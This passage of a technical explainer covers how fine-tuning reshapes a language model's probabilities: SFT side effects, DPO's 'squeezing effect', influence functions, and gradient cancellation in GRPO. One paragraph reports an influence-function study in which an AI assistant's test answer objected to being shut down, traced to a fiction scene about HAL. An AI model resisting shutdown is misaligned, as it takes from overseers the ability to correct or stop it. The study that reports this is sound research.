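The slight early rise is poor evidence of near transfer, since even a random sentence showed the same rise. A better test compares the rephrasings with the model's own original answers, which also became less likely during training. Rephrasings of the training answer fell in likelihood more slowly than the original answers did, while rephrasings of a rejected answer to the same prompt fell about as fast as the original answers. The pattern reversed when Ren and Sutherland trained on the rejected answers instead, so the slower fall must come from what the model trained on.

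Some of this similarity is stylistic. Training on one ChatGPT text strongly affected the probability of others, regardless of their meaning. A falling probability doesn't mean the model has forgotten the content, because the probability applies to one exact wording among many that express the same thing.

The last row may explain some invented answers. The model learns phrases from the answer to one question and becomes more likely to use them when answering another.

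The programming benchmark showed a similar pattern over time. Results on the C++ versions improved early in SFT and then almost stopped improving, while recall kept rising. A shrinking gap would produce this if the early steps taught the algorithms and later ones mostly taught the exact Python text. But the benchmark measured how many programs passed, not the probabilities of particular texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

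### When training pushes an answer down

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. When Ren and Sutherland used it on fixed pairs written in advance, nearly all the answers they tracked became less likely, often including the preferred one after a while. The lost probability went to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect.

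It follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. In a simple classifier, a step that pushes down token $y$ with strength $c$ changes the score $z_i$ of each token by

$$\Delta z_i = c\,p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y, \qquad \Delta z_y = c\,(p_y - 1),$$

where $p_i$ is the token's current probability. The scores of likely tokens therefore rise most. Here is an invented case with four tokens and $c = 1$:

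| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.103. Almost all of A's gain comes from B and C, which the training did not target. Pushing down A instead makes all the other tokens more likely.

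In one of the language models, the total log probability of the most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes of DPO. These tokens needn't form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes start repeating phrases.

They tested the explanation by first running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely texts. This made the model slightly worse before DPO. After four passes of DPO, however, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a normally trained model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%.

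GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts. But the model has just written those attempts, so most of their tokens were fairly likely, and the effect should usually be closer to the last column of the table. This may be one reason training on the model's current answers does less damage. Less damage isn't guaranteed, because a failed attempt can still contain unlikely tokens.

### From an answer back to its training examples

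The same measurement can run backwards. Researchers start with an answer and look for the training examples that made it more likely.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the effect of individual training images on image recognition without using gradients. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each image was therefore in the training data of about 1,400 models and absent for about 600. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the image's counterfactual effect on the models' accuracy on every test image. They measure memorisation as a training image's effect on accuracy on that same image.

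They looked for pairs of training and test images with the same label in which the model had memorised the training image, and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, with 1,462 different test images. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect this large. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. Training on an unusual example can therefore lead a model both to memorise it and to get better at a similar one, so it is misleading to treat memorisation and generalisation as opposites.

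These pairs involve only about 3% of the test images, but the method cannot detect small effects. With 1,400 models trained on a given image and 600 trained without it, an estimate has a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points. Since there are millions of possible pairs, a five-point effect could not be distinguished from chance. The training images could therefore have had many small effects on less similar test images.

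#### Influence in language models

For language models, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated the effects from gradients instead. If $L(x')$ is the loss on an answer the model gives, the influence of a training text $x$ on that answer is

$$I(x \to x') = \nabla L(x')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x).$$

Without the matrix $H$, this would be the inner product again. $H$ measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. If the rest of the training data tightly constrains the weights in some direction, one more text can't move them far that way, so $H^{-1}$ reduces its influence there. $H$ is too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of weights, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it.

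"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" covers models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. In one test answer, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay.

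Larger models also generalised more abstractly in programming, in mathematics and across languages. But a training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Berglund and colleagues found the same limit in the same year by fine-tuning models on invented facts.

No single text accounted for an answer. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plot the distribution of influence for eight answers. No text had that much influence on any of them, and even values above 0.1 were rare. The influence was still very uneven. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of texts contributed 12% to 52% of the total positive influence on an answer.

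These results concern pretraining, and Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the texts. Later fine-tuning experiments support the finding about languages more directly. For example, Wu, Das and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts in English, and the models could then answer questions about those facts in German and Japanese.

### Small steps and unreliable estimates

The inner product accurately predicts the change in loss only for small steps. If the learning rate in the two-weight example were 2 instead of 0.1, the predicted fall in the loss on the similar question would be 2.0. But that loss starts at 0.693 and can't go below zero, and it would actually fall by about 0.67.

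Over a long training run, the effects of the individual steps add up:

$$L_T(x') - L_0(x') \approx -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L_t(x') \cdot \nabla L_t(x).$$

The subscript $t$ marks the weights at each step. Both gradients change during training, so the inner product at the first step may predict the total poorly. Training on the sail problem took up to 2,000 steps, and SFT in the programming benchmark took 900 to reach a recall of 0.6.

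Ren and Sutherland rely on a weaker assumption, that an example's relative influence on other examples stays fairly stable. In the digit network, this held after an early unsettled phase, even though the size of $K$ changed considerably. The evidence for language models is less direct and covers only a few passes through the data. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) similarly objects that studies of single updates in reinforcement learning miss how the model changes cumulatively. It instead follows the probabilities of the most likely tokens throughout training.

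The classical formula for influence functions also assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, which isn't true of large language models. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate what would happen if a model trained further on one text while staying close to its current weights and outputs. Their estimates matched this quantity well in tests, but they did not check whether that quantity matches the result of real retraining. They also found the plain inner product clearly less accurate. In an 810-million-weight model, the texts with the highest inner products had no visible connection to the answer.

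Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They give three reasons: the approximation of $H^{-1}$ has errors, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in the weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in behaviour. The last problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. Influence estimates are therefore more useful for choosing which examples to test by retraining than for replacing retraining.

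### Common features of right and wrong attempts

The size of the gap helps explain why the source of the SFT answers matters. In the programming benchmark, a typical token had a probability of about 0.77 in the model's own answers and 0.23 in those from GPT-OSS-20B. The gap at the correct token is one minus its probability, so it was roughly three times as large for the outside answers. If the gradients were similar, the outside answers would also have larger side effects. But this can't explain why the model's own answers made it better at unpaired problems, since a small gap could just as well produce small losses as small improvements.

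The first-order calculation also points to a difference between SFT and GRPO. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log probability of attempt $i$, and $g'$ the gradient for an answer to another problem. Leaving out clipping, the KL penalty and adjustments for length, one GRPO step changes the log probability of that other answer in proportion to

$$\sum_i \hat{A}^i\, g' \cdot g_i = \sum_i \hat{A}^i\, g' \cdot (g_i - \bar{g}),$$

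where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient over the group. The two sides are equal because the advantages add up to zero. Anything that contributes equally to the gradients of all the attempts cancels out.

Suppose all eight attempts at the maze problem are in Python and use the word "lava" in similar ways. GRPO then does little to reinforce either feature, because the contributions from passing and failing attempts mostly cancel, and the update comes mostly from the differences between the programs that pass and those that fail. SFT has no such cancellation, so it reinforces the Python style and wording of the reference answer along with the algorithm.

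This could be why GRPO kept improving in C++ after SFT had stopped. RFT, which also lacks cancellation because it trains only on correct answers, did no better than SFT in C++. This is still a conjecture, because the benchmark did not measure gradients and GRPO also used a much lower learning rate.

The same reasoning could explain a general gain. If the failed attempts differ from the successful ones mainly because they never reach an answer, the update mostly teaches the model to reach one, which could help on other problems too.

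Ren and Sutherland caution that their framework doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, because it assumes the training text is given in advance. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, where the strength of the update differs from token to token and the training answers change at every iteration. Analyzing GRPO therefore requires following a changing set of examples, even if the model trains on only one problem.

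For both methods, the formula takes the overlap between gradients as given. Researchers can measure that overlap for the maze and the railway, but the theory doesn't explain why a particular model represents the two problems in similar ways, so it can't predict a generalisation radius from the text of the problems alone.
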